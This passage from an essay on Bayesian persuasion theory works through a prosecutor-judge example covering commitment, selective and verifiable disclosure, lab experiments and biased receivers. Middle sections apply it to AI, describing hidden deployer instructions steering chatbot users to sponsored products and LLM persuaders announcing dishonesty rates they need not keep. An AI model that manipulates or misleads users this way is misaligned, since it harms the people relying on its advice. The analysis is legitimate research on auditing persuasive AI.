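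Whether the prosecutor is really committed makes no difference to the judge, because her verdicts are no more accurate with his report than without it. But a Receiver with more options can gain from a weaker institution. In one of the paper's examples, a country's leader wants a firm to invest, and the central bank reports on the economy, which is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm invests heavily if it is at least 75 percent sure the economy is good, not at all if it is at least 75 percent sure the economy is bad, and a little in between. With a fully independent bank, the leader commissions a vague report, and the firm's expected profit is 1/4, the same as without a report. If the bank resists her influence only two times in three, the firm won't believe good news from a vague report, so she has to commission a fully truthful one, which raises the firm's expected profit to 1/3.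 If the bank resists less often than that, even a truthful report can't persuade the firm to invest heavily, and the leader does best to say nothing.

### When the judge can see only the totals

Outsiders often can't observe how a Sender treats individual cases, but they can count his messages. For instance, many universities publish their grade distributions but not how they graded each student. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) call a disclosure policy credible if the Sender can't gain by shuffling messages among cases while keeping the number of each message the same.

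The prosecutor's policy is credible if the judge can see how often he reports "guilty." He can't raise the figure from 60 percent of defendants to 100 without her noticing. He could still swap a guilty defendant's report with an innocent one's, but he would gain nothing, because a conviction is worth the same to him whether or not the defendant is guilty. Lin and Liu show that every policy is credible for a Sender who, like the prosecutor, has a payoff that doesn't depend on the state.

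The prosecutor's scheme is somewhat fragile, though. He loses nothing by shuffling the reports either, and if he handed out his 60 "guilty" reports at random, they would again be worthless. A slight preference in either direction determines whether the scheme survives. Lin and Liu illustrate this with a school and a used car seller. As in the prosecutor's case, 30 percent of the students or cars are good, and the employer or buyer wants at least even odds of getting a good one. The school would rather place a good student than a weak one, so it has a reason to pass all the good ones, and employers hire 60 percent of its students. The seller likes every sale equally, but an unsold good car is worth more to him than an unsold bad one. With 100 cars, he would fail all 30 good ones and pass 60 of the 70 bad ones, still passing 60 percent in total. Buyers foresee this, so he sells nothing.

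Counting messages also requires a long record. If five of ten defendants happened to be guilty, a prosecutor who had to report "guilty" six times would be more accurate than usual. Lin and Liu show that such variation stops mattering as the number of cases grows.

### Tests the judge never hears about

A prosecutor who reports his official investigation honestly might still run another one in private. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a Sender following his best policy would never want to generate further information, but they assume the Receiver would also see it. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, consider a Sender who commits to one public test, then secretly runs more and discloses whichever outcomes he chooses. To show that the concern is practical, they cite a count of 4,209 clinical trials whose results legally had to be reported within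 a year. Only 40.9 percent met that deadline.

The prosecutor in the standard example gains nothing from secret tests. When the official result is "guilty", the judge already convicts, and when it is "innocent", she is certain of innocence and no later test can change her mind. That changes if she can also convict on a lesser charge. Suppose she convicts on the lesser charge once she is one-third sure of guilt and on the full charge once she is two-thirds sure, and that these convictions are worth 2 and 3 to him. His best official investigation now leaves her exactly one-third sure in 90 percent of cases. In those cases, he would like to run a conclusive test in secret and reveal the result only if it proves guilt. Because the judge knows this, she would treat his silence as a sign of innocence and might no longer convict even on the lesser charge.

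The damage depends on the Receiver not knowing how many tests the Sender could have run. If she knew the limit was two, he could run two uninformative tests and show her both to prove that he had hidden nothing. Dai and colleagues show that when she is uncertain enough about the limit, he can't get his full-commitment payoff in any equilibrium.

Arieli and Stewart go further and make all the tests private, yet reach a more optimistic result. Their Sender repeats one test as often as he can and shows the most favourable outcome. Suppose the prosecutor can run either one test or two, with equal probability, and the judge doesn't know which. If each test flagged 3/7 of innocent defendants, the possible second attempt would flag too many of them for the judge to convict. He can instead choose a stricter test that flags 32 percent. If she took a positive result at face value, she would be 57 percent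 sure of guilt. Allowing for the chance that he tried twice, she is 50 percent sure, and convicts. He wins his 60 percent of cases without committing to what he gathers or discloses.

The two papers differ on the lesser-charge case because they make different assumptions about how the judge reacts to evidence she didn't expect. Arieli and Stewart's main result lets her believe anything after such evidence, even something it rules out, and her hostile reaction deters the prosecutor from trying other tests. Dai and colleagues don't allow this, which seems more realistic, since a judge who receives conclusive proof of guilt is unlikely to acquit just because she hadn't expected the test. In both papers, however, the Sender can't forge a result. The prosecutor needs this part of commitment most, and it is the part that an agent writing free text most obviously lacks.

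### What could commit a trained model

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how likely the model is to give each possible reply to an input. Once the developer stops changing the weights and fixes the method for picking a reply, the model has a disclosure policy in the economists' exact sense. The developer sets this policy before the user asks a question, as the theory requires.

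Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the policy is fixed and that the Receiver knows what it is. Freezing a model's weights doesn't tell the user what its policy is. For example, the judge might get advice from one of two frozen models. The first follows the prosecutor's best policy, and the second says "guilty" about everyone. If she thinks she is equally likely to be dealing with either, hearing "guilty" leaves her only 37.5 percent sure that the defendant is guilty, so she acquits. The first model therefore gets no convictions, even though its policy never changes.

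The Receiver's ignorance can also help the Sender. If she mistakes the model that always says "guilty" for the other one, she convicts all 100 defendants, 70 of them innocent. The 60 percent ceiling holds only if she is right about the policy she faces. A persuader whose habits people misjudge can do better than the theory's optimum, and has less reason to be informative.

Even if a model's weights are frozen, its policy may change, because the company deploying it can add instructions that the user never sees. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, such instructions were enough to steer shoppers toward sponsored titles. The model's behavior depends on its weights, instructions and settings, and the company can change the last two overnight. If it changed them in some conversations and not others, the user would be in the position of the judge with the unreliable laboratory. With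 the prosecutor's numbers, the model's advice would remain persuasive as long as the announced version handled at least four in seven conversations.

Publishing the policy informs the user only if the description is accurate. A developer's document may describe how the developer wants the model to behave, and a user can't tell from a single conversation whether it does behave that way. The description also has to be fairly specific. "The assistant may favour our partners' products" leaves out how often the assistant recommends a product that doesn't suit her, which she needs to know to apply Bayes' rule.

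Repeated use can supply some of this information. *Persuasion for the long run* (Best and Quigley, 2024) shows that a public record of coarse summary statistics about past accuracy can replace commitment for a Sender who cares about his reputation. A system that talks to millions of people could generate such a record quickly, but each user sees only her own conversations and often never learns whether the advice was good.

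An outside auditor could do better by running the model on cases with known answers. The easiest result to publish would be how often the model recommends each action. By Lin and Liu's result, those frequencies could be enough to check a persuader that gains equally from every acceptance. They would not be enough for a shop that earned more on products that suited few people. The shop assistant's best policy recommends the product to 50 customers in 100, and a chatbot could match that figure by recommending it to 50 of the 60 customers it doesn't suit and none of the 40 it does.

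To rule this out, the auditor has to measure the error rate itself. With 1,000 innocent cases, an auditor could estimate the share that a model reports as "guilty" to within about three percentage points. A judge who allowed for that margin would accept a measured rate of up to about 40 percent instead of 43, and the prosecutor would still win convictions in 58 percent of cases. It is harder to make sure that people use the same system that was audited, with the same hidden instructions. The judge might also make a commitment of her own, such as refusing to hear unaudited advice, which would give the prosecutor a reason to pay for the audit.

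### Announcing a policy in conversation

A persuader could also just tell the listener how often it misleads people. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, had language models do this. A car seller, for example, might say that if the car is bad, there is an 80 percent chance he will lie about it and a 20 percent chance he will be honest. The listener can then use these figures to work out what his recommendation is worth. If $p_0$ is the prior probability that the offer is good, and the listener gains $u_+$ from accepting a good offer and loses $|u_-|$ by accepting a bad one, the highest rate of dishonesty the persuader can admit to without losing her is

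$$\lambda^*=\frac{p_0\,u_+}{(1-p_0)\,|u_-|}$$

With the prosecutor's numbers, this is $0.3/0.7$, the familiar 3/7.

The main experiment used 100 everyday scenarios, such as a horticulturist urging a sceptical neighbour to try vertical farming. Another model assigned each scenario probabilities and payoffs so that a listener with no further information would rationally refuse. Eight models acted as persuaders and five as listeners. Some persuaders announced a policy and showed their calculations, and others expressed the same reasoning in ordinary speech. For comparison, He and colleagues tried a simple appeal and a stronger rhetorical one that announced no policy.

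When the persuader DeepSeek-V3.1 was given the probabilities and payoffs, listeners accepted 98 percent of the proposals that came with calculations, 83 percent of those in ordinary speech, 58 percent after the simple appeal and 56 percent after the rhetorical one. When the models had to infer the numbers from the story, the gap narrowed, and ordinary speech did best, at 96 percent against 84 and 86 for the two appeals. Separately, 25 AI researchers compared pairs of messages and judged those with an announced policy more persuasive 61 percent of the time, but nobody tested whether the messages changed the researchers' own decisions.

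Some of this success had little to do with the reasoning. In a follow-up with a newer model, listeners who had been taught the theory accepted 80 percent of proposals with correct calculations and 56 percent of those with incorrect ones. But they also accepted 75 percent of those whose calculations had the right form but no bearing on the decision. The human readers said the visible arithmetic made the messages seem authoritative, even when they hadn't fully checked it.

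Ordinary speech also conveyed the policy inaccurately. After thousands of further conversations, He and colleagues asked the listening models how likely the persuader was to recommend a bad offer, relative to a good one. Listeners who had seen calculations gave almost exactly the announced ratio. Those who had heard the ordinary-speech version estimated it about 0.09 too low, so the persuader seemed more honest than its announced policy implied.

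Nothing in the experiment made the persuaders keep to what they announced. In the farming scenario, the technique has an 80 percent chance of working, and under the listed policy the persuader recommends it 30 percent of the time when it won't work. A persuader who followed that policy would therefore advise against it in 14 percent of cases. But in the version with calculations, the model was instructed to aim for acceptance every time, and was given the probabilities but not whether the technique would work for this neighbour. The success rates measure whether listeners believed the announcement, not whether it was true.

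A rational listener has no reason to believe the Sender's announced policy. A prosecutor who planned to call every defendant guilty would announce the same 3/7 rate of calling innocent defendants guilty as one who planned to keep his word, since it is the highest rate that still gets convictions. As He and colleagues acknowledge, this leads to an "infinite regress of skepticism," in which any promise to follow the policy would need another promise behind it. They suggest that admitting to some dishonesty is more believable than claiming perfect honesty. This may be true of many listeners, but a Sender who knows this can make the admission and then lie as often as he likes.

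A small pilot with 30 scenarios suggests that acceptance depends heavily on the listener not thinking of this. When He and colleagues had the listening model reason about why the persuader would make such an announcement, acceptance fell from 97 percent to 33 percent. It recovered to 57 percent when the persuader addressed that suspicion in advance, even though nothing held the persuader to its word.

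## What can be achieved with true statements alone

Even if nobody can hold the prosecutor to a policy, the law might still stop him from stating falsehoods. He is then limited to verifiable disclosure. Once he knows whether the defendant is guilty, he can be vague or say nothing, but anything he says must be true and provable. In Sobel's terms, he may tell the truth without telling the whole truth. Under these rules, he sometimes wins as many convictions as he would if he could commit to a policy, sometimes half as many, and sometimes fewer than half.

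### Why silence reveals bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist selling boxes that each hold between 0 and 100 apples. The buyer can't see inside, but she knows the seller has counted the apples and can't lie. If he says nothing, she can conclude the box is empty, because with even three apples he would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", there must be exactly six, because with seven he could have said "at least seven" and charged more. She always assumes the worst that his statement allows, so he does best to state the exact number.

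Economists call this process unraveling. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose only those with 3.8 or more reveal their grades. The silent students then average 2.9, so those between 2.9 and 3.8 would rather reveal their grades than have people assume they have a 2.9. Once they do, the average of the silent students falls to 2.45, and those above 2.45 reveal theirs too. This continues until everyone has revealed their grades except perhaps a student with exactly 2.0, who has nothing to gain by it.

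Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who can report or conceal each fact about his product but can't misreport any. Because he can always reveal everything, he conceals facts only if the buyer's estimate of the product's quality will be at least as high as the full facts would justify. But a rational buyer's estimates are correct on average, for the same reason that the judge's posteriors average to her prior. If they are never too low and are correct on average, they can't be too high either, so the buyer ends up with the same estimate as if she had seen everything.

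The same reasoning holds the two-state prosecutor to 30 percent: he proves guilt wherever he can, so the judge acquits whenever he is silent.

The prosecutor's policy from the commitment case no longer works because it required him to pick three in seven innocent defendants at random to get convicted, and clear the rest. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, point out that once he knows a defendant is innocent, he will always send a message that leads to a conviction if one is available, rather than leave the choice to chance.

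Grossman distinguishes a law against lying from a law that requires disclosure. The apple seller already discloses everything voluntarily, so the second law would add nothing to the first.

### What can stop the unraveling

Smith describes a model from the early 1980s in which proof costs money. Suppose a product is worth between 0 and 100, with all values equally likely, and proving its value costs the seller 10. Sellers with products worth less than 20 then stay silent, and buyers pay 10, the average value of those products, for a product without proof. A seller whose product is worth exactly 20 gets 10 with or without proof.

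The buyer may also have no worst case to assume. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, show that full disclosure fails if a Sender wants to seem better than he is and there is no limit to how bad the news can be. For example, investors have to put some value on a silent firm, and a firm whose news is slightly worse than that value will prefer to stay silent.

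The Receiver may also not have time to hear everything. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and she assumes that the others are no better than the worst one he mentioned. Suppose a product's quality is the average of three unrelated test scores, each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and he can tell her only one. He reports the best, a 90. She infers that the other two lie between 0 and 90, so she estimates the quality at 60. If she had treated them as typical scores, her estimate would have been about 63. Her estimates are still right on average, but she can't distinguish a product that scored 90, 85 and 80 from one that scored 90, 10 and 5.

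Some facts can't be proved at a reasonable cost. A doctor may know that he is the best ulcer specialist in the world, but a patient can't check. Grossman shows that a guarantee can then replace disclosure. A lawyer can charge much less if he loses the case, and a manufacturer can promise to pay if a machine breaks down. Customers then treat anything less than a full warranty with the same suspicion as silence. For this to work, customers must be able to observe the outcome later, and their own behavior must not affect it.

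### When the Receiver doesn't know what the Sender knows

The apple buyer can draw conclusions from the seller's silence because she knows he has counted the apples. If he might not have counted them, an unlabelled box could hold any number.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing what the firm earns. One explanation, as Smith presents it, is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news, because a manager with no news can't prove that he has none.

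Suppose that a manager has news with probability 0.6, and that good and bad news are equally likely. Out of 100 firms, 30 have good news and announce it. Another 30 have bad news and say nothing. The other 40 have no news and also say nothing, though 20 of them are in fact good firms. An investor who meets a silent firm should therefore believe that it is good with probability

$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{silence})=\frac{0.4\times0.5}{0.4+0.6\times0.5}=\frac{0.2}{0.7}\approx0.286$$

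If she knew that every manager had news, this would be 0. The managers with bad news have gained by hiding it, and they will keep doing so because revealing it would bring them down to 0.

Investors don't lose on average, since their beliefs still average 0.5. The uninformed firms are worse off. If such a firm could prove that it had no news, investors would put its chance of being good at 0.5 instead of 0.286.

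When the Receiver faces a yes-or-no decision, a small change in how sure she must be can have a large effect. Suppose each of the 100 firms sells a product, and a customer buys if she is at least 25 percent sure it is good. If a firm stays silent, she is 28.6 percent sure, so all 100 firms make the sale, including the 30 that know their product is bad. If she needs to be 30 percent sure, only the 30 firms with proof make a sale. Firms with bad news then gain nothing by hiding it, but the 40 uninformed firms lose sales because the customer knows a silent firm may be hiding bad news.

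This kind of hiding can't help the prosecutor, even though the judge is unsure what he knows. She acquits at the start, and his silence can never make her more suspicious, so she still acquits when he says nothing. If he has conclusive evidence in only 60 percent of cases, he convicts 18 percent of defendants. Hiding bad news can only help a Sender keep a decision that was already going his way. The prosecutor in Arieli and Stewart's model also faces a judge who is unsure how much he could have found out, but he does better because he can choose how conclusive his tests are.

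News usually comes in degrees. If news can be worth anything from 0 to 100 and a manager has none 40 percent of the time, the equation in Smith's lecture implies that informed managers hide everything below about 39. Investors value a silent firm at that same amount, so a manager whose news is worth exactly that much doesn't care whether he reveals it. The more likely it is that managers have no news, the more bad news they can hide, though they never hide news that is better than average.

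Hummel and colleagues prove that Senders in such situations always withhold something, and that what they withhold depends on what they want. Managers who only want a high share price hide the worst news and disclose moderately bad news. Managers whose interests are close to the investors' disclose the worst news and hide moderately bad news.

Smith thinks Dye's model suits drug development, where trial results arrive at unpredictable times and outsiders can't tell whether a company has them yet. It suits earnings forecasts less well, because a firm probably always knows something about its own earnings. Managers also announce bad news more often than the models can explain, perhaps because they fear lawsuits or want a reputation for candour. The models also assume that investors reason correctly about silence, which experiments can test.

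### True statements that cover several cases

In the two-state example, the prosecutor's only vague statement conveys no information. If cases differ in more ways, he can make vague statements that convey some. Suppose there are ten equally likely kinds of case, numbered 1 to 10, and the defendant is guilty in kinds 1 to 3 and innocent in the rest. The prosecutor knows which kind he has.

When a case is one of kinds 1 to 6, the prosecutor tells the judge so. Three of those six kinds are guilty, so she is 50 percent sure of guilt and convicts. Otherwise, he tells her the case is one of kinds 7 to 10, and she acquits. He wins 60 percent of cases, the same as under commitment, without committing to anything or lying.

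For this to last, he must have no reason to say anything else once he knows the facts.

| Actual kind of case | What he says | Verdict | Could he do better with another true statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 (guilty) | "One of 1 to 6" | Convict | No, he already has his conviction |
| 4 to 6 (innocent) | "One of 1 to 6" | Convict | No, he already has his conviction |
| 7 to 10 (innocent) | "One of 7 to 10" | Acquit | No, "one of 1 to 6" would be false, and the judge acquits after every other statement open to him |

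The last row depends on how the judge reacts to statements she didn't expect. Suppose the case is of kind 7, an innocent kind, and the prosecutor says "this is one of kinds 1, 2, 3 and 7". Taken at face value, that makes guilt 75 percent likely. But the judge is sceptical. If an unexpected statement leaves any innocent kind possible, she assumes the case is of an innocent kind. Any true statement about this case must leave kind 7 possible, so no unexpected true statement can persuade her to convict. Saying nothing leaves all ten kinds possible, and she acquits then too.

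Her scepticism is reasonable, because the prosecutor had something to gain from a new statement only in kind 7. In kinds 1 to 3, he could have won with his usual one.

Because the judge can only convict or acquit, the apple buyer's reasoning doesn't undo this arrangement. An apple seller with more apples than his label implies loses money until he corrects it. A prosecutor with a guilty defendant gains nothing by making the judge certain, because she already convicts when she is 50 percent sure. If she instead set the sentence in proportion to her belief in the defendant's guilt, a prosecutor who wanted long sentences would reveal every guilty case to get the full term. The statement "one of 1 to 6" would then cover only innocent defendants, so it would no longer persuade her.

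But the judge could refuse to accept the vague statement. If she treated "one of 1 to 6" as sceptically as everything else, the prosecutor would have to name the exact kind in every guilty case, and would win only 30 percent of cases. This is also an equilibrium, meaning that neither of them could gain by acting differently alone. In other equilibria, she accepts a statement that covers one or two innocent kinds, and he wins 40 or 50 percent. The theory doesn't determine which equilibrium will occur, but it shows that he wins at least 30 percent and at most 60.

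The judge makes no mistakes at the lower extreme, a 30 percent conviction rate. At 60 percent, as under commitment, her verdicts are no more accurate than if the prosecutor had never spoken. It is a separate question whether he has deceived her, given that she knows exactly how he chooses his words.

### How finely the facts must divide

With ten kinds of case, the numbers happened to work out exactly. If we keep 30 percent of defendants guilty but divide the innocent cases into a different number of equally likely kinds, the largest share of cases the prosecutor can win changes.

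| Kinds of innocent case | Most he can include with the guilty | Judge's belief when she convicts | Convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 30% |
| 2 | 0 | 100% | 30% |
| 3 | 1 | 56% | 53% |
| 4 | 1 | 63% | 47.5% |
| 7 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 100 | 42 | 50.5% | 59.4% |

With two kinds of innocent case, each makes up 35 percent of all cases. Grouping either kind with the guilty cases would leave the judge less than 50 percent sure of guilt, so the prosecutor can't include any innocent cases. More kinds don't always help, since he does worse with four than with three. But Titova and Zhang prove that if the Receiver has two actions and each kind of case is rare enough, the Sender can get as close as he likes to what he would win under commitment.

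The details that separate one kind of case from another don't have to relate to guilt. Titova and Zhang show this by attaching an irrelevant label to each case and letting the Sender make true statements about the label. Suppose the police arrest equal numbers of innocent people on each day of the week. The prosecutor could say, whenever it was true, "either the defendant is guilty or the police arrested him from Monday to Wednesday". This statement is true of all 30 guilty defendants and three sevenths of the 70 innocent ones, which is another 30. The day of arrest replaces the randomness in his old policy, and he isn't tempted to cheat because he can't change the day after the fact.

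He would still have to prove this odd statement without revealing which half of it was true. In the model, he can prove any true statement, however contrived. Real prosecutors are limited to the documents and witnesses they have, and there may be none that establishes exactly this much. A Sender with a large and varied file has a better chance of finding something suitable.

### When verifiable truth can replace commitment

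Titova and Zhang's general result applies to a Sender who knows the state and cares only about which action the Receiver takes. The Receiver knows that he is informed and chooses from a finite list of actions. Every equilibrium meets two conditions. First, in each state the Sender does at least as well as he would by revealing the state, because he could always do that. Second, each action is the Receiver's best choice, given the cases in which she takes it. Conversely, if a plan specifies a definite action for every state and meets both conditions, some set of true statements and sceptical beliefs on the Receiver's part will sustain it.

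The Sender can therefore match his commitment payoff if and only if one of his best commitment policies is deterministic, meaning that the state fully determines the message, and gives him at least as much in every state as full disclosure would. Titova and Zhang prove that a deterministic best policy exists if the state varies continuously and no single value has a positive probability. If the Receiver also has only two actions, one such policy meets the second condition too, so a Sender who can't lie does as well without commitment as with it.

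With three or more actions, the sender may or may not do worse without commitment. One of their examples, taken from later work by Gentzkow and Kamenica, fits a company that earns 1 from each basic plan it sells and 3 from each premium plan. The quality of the service is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 48. A customer buys the basic plan if she expects the quality to be at least 16, and the premium plan if she expects at least 32. Full disclosure earns the company an average of 1.33 per customer. Under its best policy, if the quality is between 8 and 11 or above 21, the company tells customers only that. The average quality in those cases is 32, so they buy the premium plan. If the quality is between 11 and 21, it says so, and customers buy the basic plan. This policy earns an average of 2.08 per customer. Whatever the quality, the company earns at least as much as it would by revealing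 it, so it needs no commitment.

The prosecutor who can also seek a conviction on a lesser charge, worth 2 to him against 3 for the full one, is less fortunate. Under commitment he averages 1.8, by getting the lesser conviction in 90 percent of cases. But if he knows that a defendant is guilty and can prove it, he will do so to get 3 instead of 2. The judge then won't convict the remaining defendants on the lesser charge, because they are all innocent. With true statements alone, the prosecutor does best by grouping the 30 guilty defendants of every 100 with 15 innocent ones, which leaves the judge just sure enough to convict all 45 on the full charge. This averages 1.35, and is possible only if the cases are finely divided. Full disclosure would earn him 0.9, so he loses half of what persuasion could add when he can neither lie nor commit.

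### A ban on lying and a duty to disclose

In practice, a rule against lying is rarely absolute. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) studies a Sender who can lie but faces a larger penalty for bigger lies, perhaps because an auditor may catch him or because he dislikes lying. In the equilibria the paper focuses on, almost every Sender exaggerates, and the Receiver discounts what he says. A Sender who told the truth would do badly, because the Receiver would discount that too. She can work out the truth from lower claims, but not always from the highest ones, because Senders with the best news have no room left to exaggerate and bunch together at the top of the scale. As the penalty for lying grows, the messages come close to the truth.

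A perfectly enforced ban on false statements can prevent half of the prosecutor's convictions or none of them, depending on how finely he can describe the facts and what the judge knows about his information. The ban protects her completely when there are only two possible facts and she knows that he knows which is true, but it may not protect her at all when he can choose among many true descriptions.

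A duty to disclose would be redundant for Grossman's apple seller, but it would change the outcome for this prosecutor. With ten kinds of case, a law requiring him to name the exact kind would cut his conviction rate from 60 percent to 30 percent and end wrongful convictions. If the judge knew that he could name the kind, she could get the same result without a law by asking "which of the six?" and acquitting if he didn't answer.

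## How Receivers depart from Bayes' rule, and what framing adds

So far, the judge has protected herself by considering the policy behind a report when deciding how much weight to give it, and by assuming the worst when the prosecutor is vague or silent. To test whether people reason this way, economists have paid volunteers to play the Sender and the Receiver.

### Persuasion in the laboratory

Fréchette and colleagues recruited 384 undergraduates at New York University for a game much like the prosecutor's. An urn holds one red ball and two blue ones, and one ball is drawn at random. The Receiver earns $2 if she guesses its color correctly. The Sender earns $2 if the Receiver guesses red, whatever the ball's color. With no information the Receiver should guess blue, but a Sender who can commit to a policy can get a rational Receiver to guess red two thirds of the time.

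At the start of each round, the Sender announced how likely he was to send "red", "blue" or a blank message for each color of ball. He then saw the ball and could secretly revise his choice. The message came from the announced policy with a 20, 80 or 100 percent chance, depending on the treatment, and otherwise from the revised choice. Some Senders could send any message, while others could leave it blank but couldn't name the wrong color.

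To measure how much the Senders revealed, Fréchette and colleagues calculated the correlation between the ball's color and the guess a perfect Bayesian would have made. A correlation of 1 means a Sender revealed everything, and 0 means he revealed nothing useful.

| Chance that the announced policy applies | Sender can lie: predicted | Sender can lie: observed | Sender can't lie: predicted | Sender can't lie: observed |
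|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

As the theory predicts, stronger commitment led Senders to reveal more information when they could lie and less when they couldn't. Senders also departed from their announced policies when they benefited from doing so. With 80 percent commitment and lying allowed, the average correlation was 0.43 for the announced policies and 0.02 for the revised ones.

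The largest surprise, in the bottom row, is that Senders under full commitment revealed far more when they couldn't lie. The ability to lie shouldn't matter there, because a Sender who can't lie can use the blank message exactly as a liar would use "red". Fréchette and colleagues trace much of the gap to "commitment blindness", in which some Senders choose a policy as if nothing will hold them to it. With 80 percent commitment and lying allowed, about 30 percent of the strategies amounted to announcing "red" for every ball, which gives the Receiver no information. When Senders couldn't lie, the same mistake led them to prove that every red ball was red, which let the Receiver work out the color of every ball. A dislike of lying can't explain the gap, because it would have made the Senders who could lie more informative than predicted, and they were less informative.

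A ban on false statements therefore protected Receivers even where the theory predicts it would have no effect. But the protection came from the Senders' mistakes, so it would disappear if a Sender had enough practice to avoid them.

The Receivers weren't perfect Bayesians either, but most guessed consistently, choosing red once its probability passed a personal threshold that wasn't always one half. A Sender therefore did best by offering stronger evidence than the theory recommends. The paper's estimates imply that, if he could lie, his best policy would leave a Bayesian about 57 percent sure of red instead of exactly 50. This partial disclosure would still have earned him more than revealing everything, and revealing nothing would have earned him the least.

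### Taking silence at face value

Receivers in the urn game could see the announced policy, but outside the laboratory people usually have to guess why someone has left something out. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested how people interpret silence with a game in which Senders could disclose what they knew or keep quiet. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many Receivers were not sceptical enough about the silence unless they got repeated feedback. How much a Sender withheld depended closely on how he expected Receivers to act, and these expectations were accurate on average.

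Buyers who only partly account for a seller's silence can greatly overvalue the product. Suppose products are worth between 0 and 100, with all values equally likely, and sellers can prove the value for free. If buyers were fully rational, every seller would disclose. But suppose buyers value a silent seller's product halfway between the true average for silent sellers and 50, the average for all products. Sellers with products worth less than 33 then stay silent, and buyers value those products at 33, although they are worth less than 17 on average.

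Unlike Dye's investors, who were right about silent firms on average, these buyers overpay for silent sellers' products year after year. Feedback might teach them, but a buyer often never learns what the seller left out. Fréchette and colleagues also cite field studies in which unraveling failed for food nutrition labels and restaurant hygiene grades.

The prosecutor gains nothing from a judge who only ignores his silence, because she still thinks guilt is 30 percent likely and acquits. If she takes vague statements at face value, however, he can win all 100 cases without a single false statement. In the example with ten kinds of case, only her scepticism stopped him from describing an innocent case of kind 7 as "one of 1, 2, 3 and 7". Without that scepticism, he can make a statement like this about every innocent defendant.

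### Errors that leave the calculation intact

A Sender who knows how his Receiver goes wrong can often adjust for it. De Clippel and Zhang (2020) show in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* that the concave closure still gives his best expected payoff if the belief she forms, $D(\nu)$, depends only on the belief $\nu$ that Bayes' rule would give her, and not otherwise on the message. For each $\nu$, he plots his payoff when she believes $D(\nu)$, then takes the concave closure of the plot as before.

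One common error is conservatism, in which the Receiver moves only part of the way from her prior to the correct posterior. Another is base-rate neglect, in which she gives her prior too little weight. A formula that David Grether proposed in 1980 covers base-rate neglect and several other errors. For the judge, it is

$$\frac{P(\text{guilty})}{P(\text{innocent})}=\left(\frac{\pi(m\mid\text{guilty})}{\pi(m\mid\text{innocent})}\right)^{\beta}\left(\frac{0.3}{0.7}\right)^{\alpha}$$

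Bayes' rule sets both exponents to 1. An $\alpha$ below 1 is base-rate neglect. She reads too much into the evidence when $\beta$ is above 1 and too little when it is below 1. Each error moves the edge of the prosecutor's step, which changes his conviction rate.

| Judge | Correct probability of guilt at which she convicts | Most convictions he can win |
|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 50% | 60% |
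| Moves half as far as she should | 70% | 43% |
| Neglects the base rate ($\alpha=0.5$, $\beta=1$) | 40% | 76% |
| Never changes her mind | Never convicts | 0% |

De Clippel and Zhang cite several studies that found such mistakes, including base-rate neglect, among real judges. A judge who completely ignored the base rate would be 50 percent sure of guilt after any report that was equally likely for guilty and innocent defendants. The prosecutor could then win every case with an uninformative report.

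The method works only if the Receiver's belief depends on how likely the message was in each state relative to the others, and not on its wording or on what other messages she might have received. Correlation neglect, the error of treating repeated evidence as independent, breaks this condition. Suppose the prosecutor calls ten witnesses who repeat one laboratory result, and the judge counts it ten times. The laboratory can then flag every guilty defendant and 92 percent of the innocent ones, and the judge will still convict everyone it flags, which is 94 percent of all defendants. De Clippel and Zhang discuss a proof by Levy, de Barreda and Razin that a Sender can come close to his ideal outcome when the Receiver makes this error, provided he can send enough pieces of evidence.

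Errors in updating can also mean that the Sender needs to do more than recommend an action. With two states, recommendations are still enough as long as stronger evidence for a state never lowers the Receiver's belief in it. With three or more, a Receiver who overreacts to evidence may take an action after either of two messages but refuse it if the Sender merges them into one recommendation.

A Receiver's mistakes in updating can help or hurt the Sender, depending on what the Sender wants. A conservative Receiver moves her belief less than Bayes' rule requires. She is harder to persuade when the Sender, like the prosecutor, wants the same action in every state, but a Sender who also cares about the state may prefer her. In de Clippel and Zhang's example, an employee named Abe reports on a venture that is equally likely to succeed or fail. If he leads it, he gains 1 if it succeeds and loses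 2 if it fails. His manager will give it to a colleague, Bob, if she becomes more than 80 percent sure of success, so Abe must avoid sounding too encouraging. With a Bayesian manager, his average payoff is 0.25. If she moves her belief only nine tenths as far as Bayes' rule requires, he can reveal more before she turns to Bob, and his average payoff rises to 0.30.

The Receiver can also gain from her own error. The car salesman recommends his car to everyone with a fit above 0.4. A Bayesian buyer then expects a fit of exactly 0.7, the minimum she requires, so she is no better off than if she had stayed at home. Suppose instead that customers distrust the car, and estimate their fit by giving two thirds of the weight to the correct figure and one third to a pessimistic 0.4. To sell anything, he has to raise the correct figure to 0.85 by recommending the car only to people with a fit above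 0.7, who are exactly the people who should buy it.

### When the two sides start from different beliefs

Even two perfect Bayesians can disagree if they have different priors. Suppose the prosecutor correctly believes that 30 percent of defendants are guilty, but the judge thinks it is 40 percent. His investigation can then flag two thirds of the innocent defendants instead of three sevenths, and he wins 77 percent of cases. If she thinks it is 20 percent, he can flag only a quarter of them and wins 47.5 percent.

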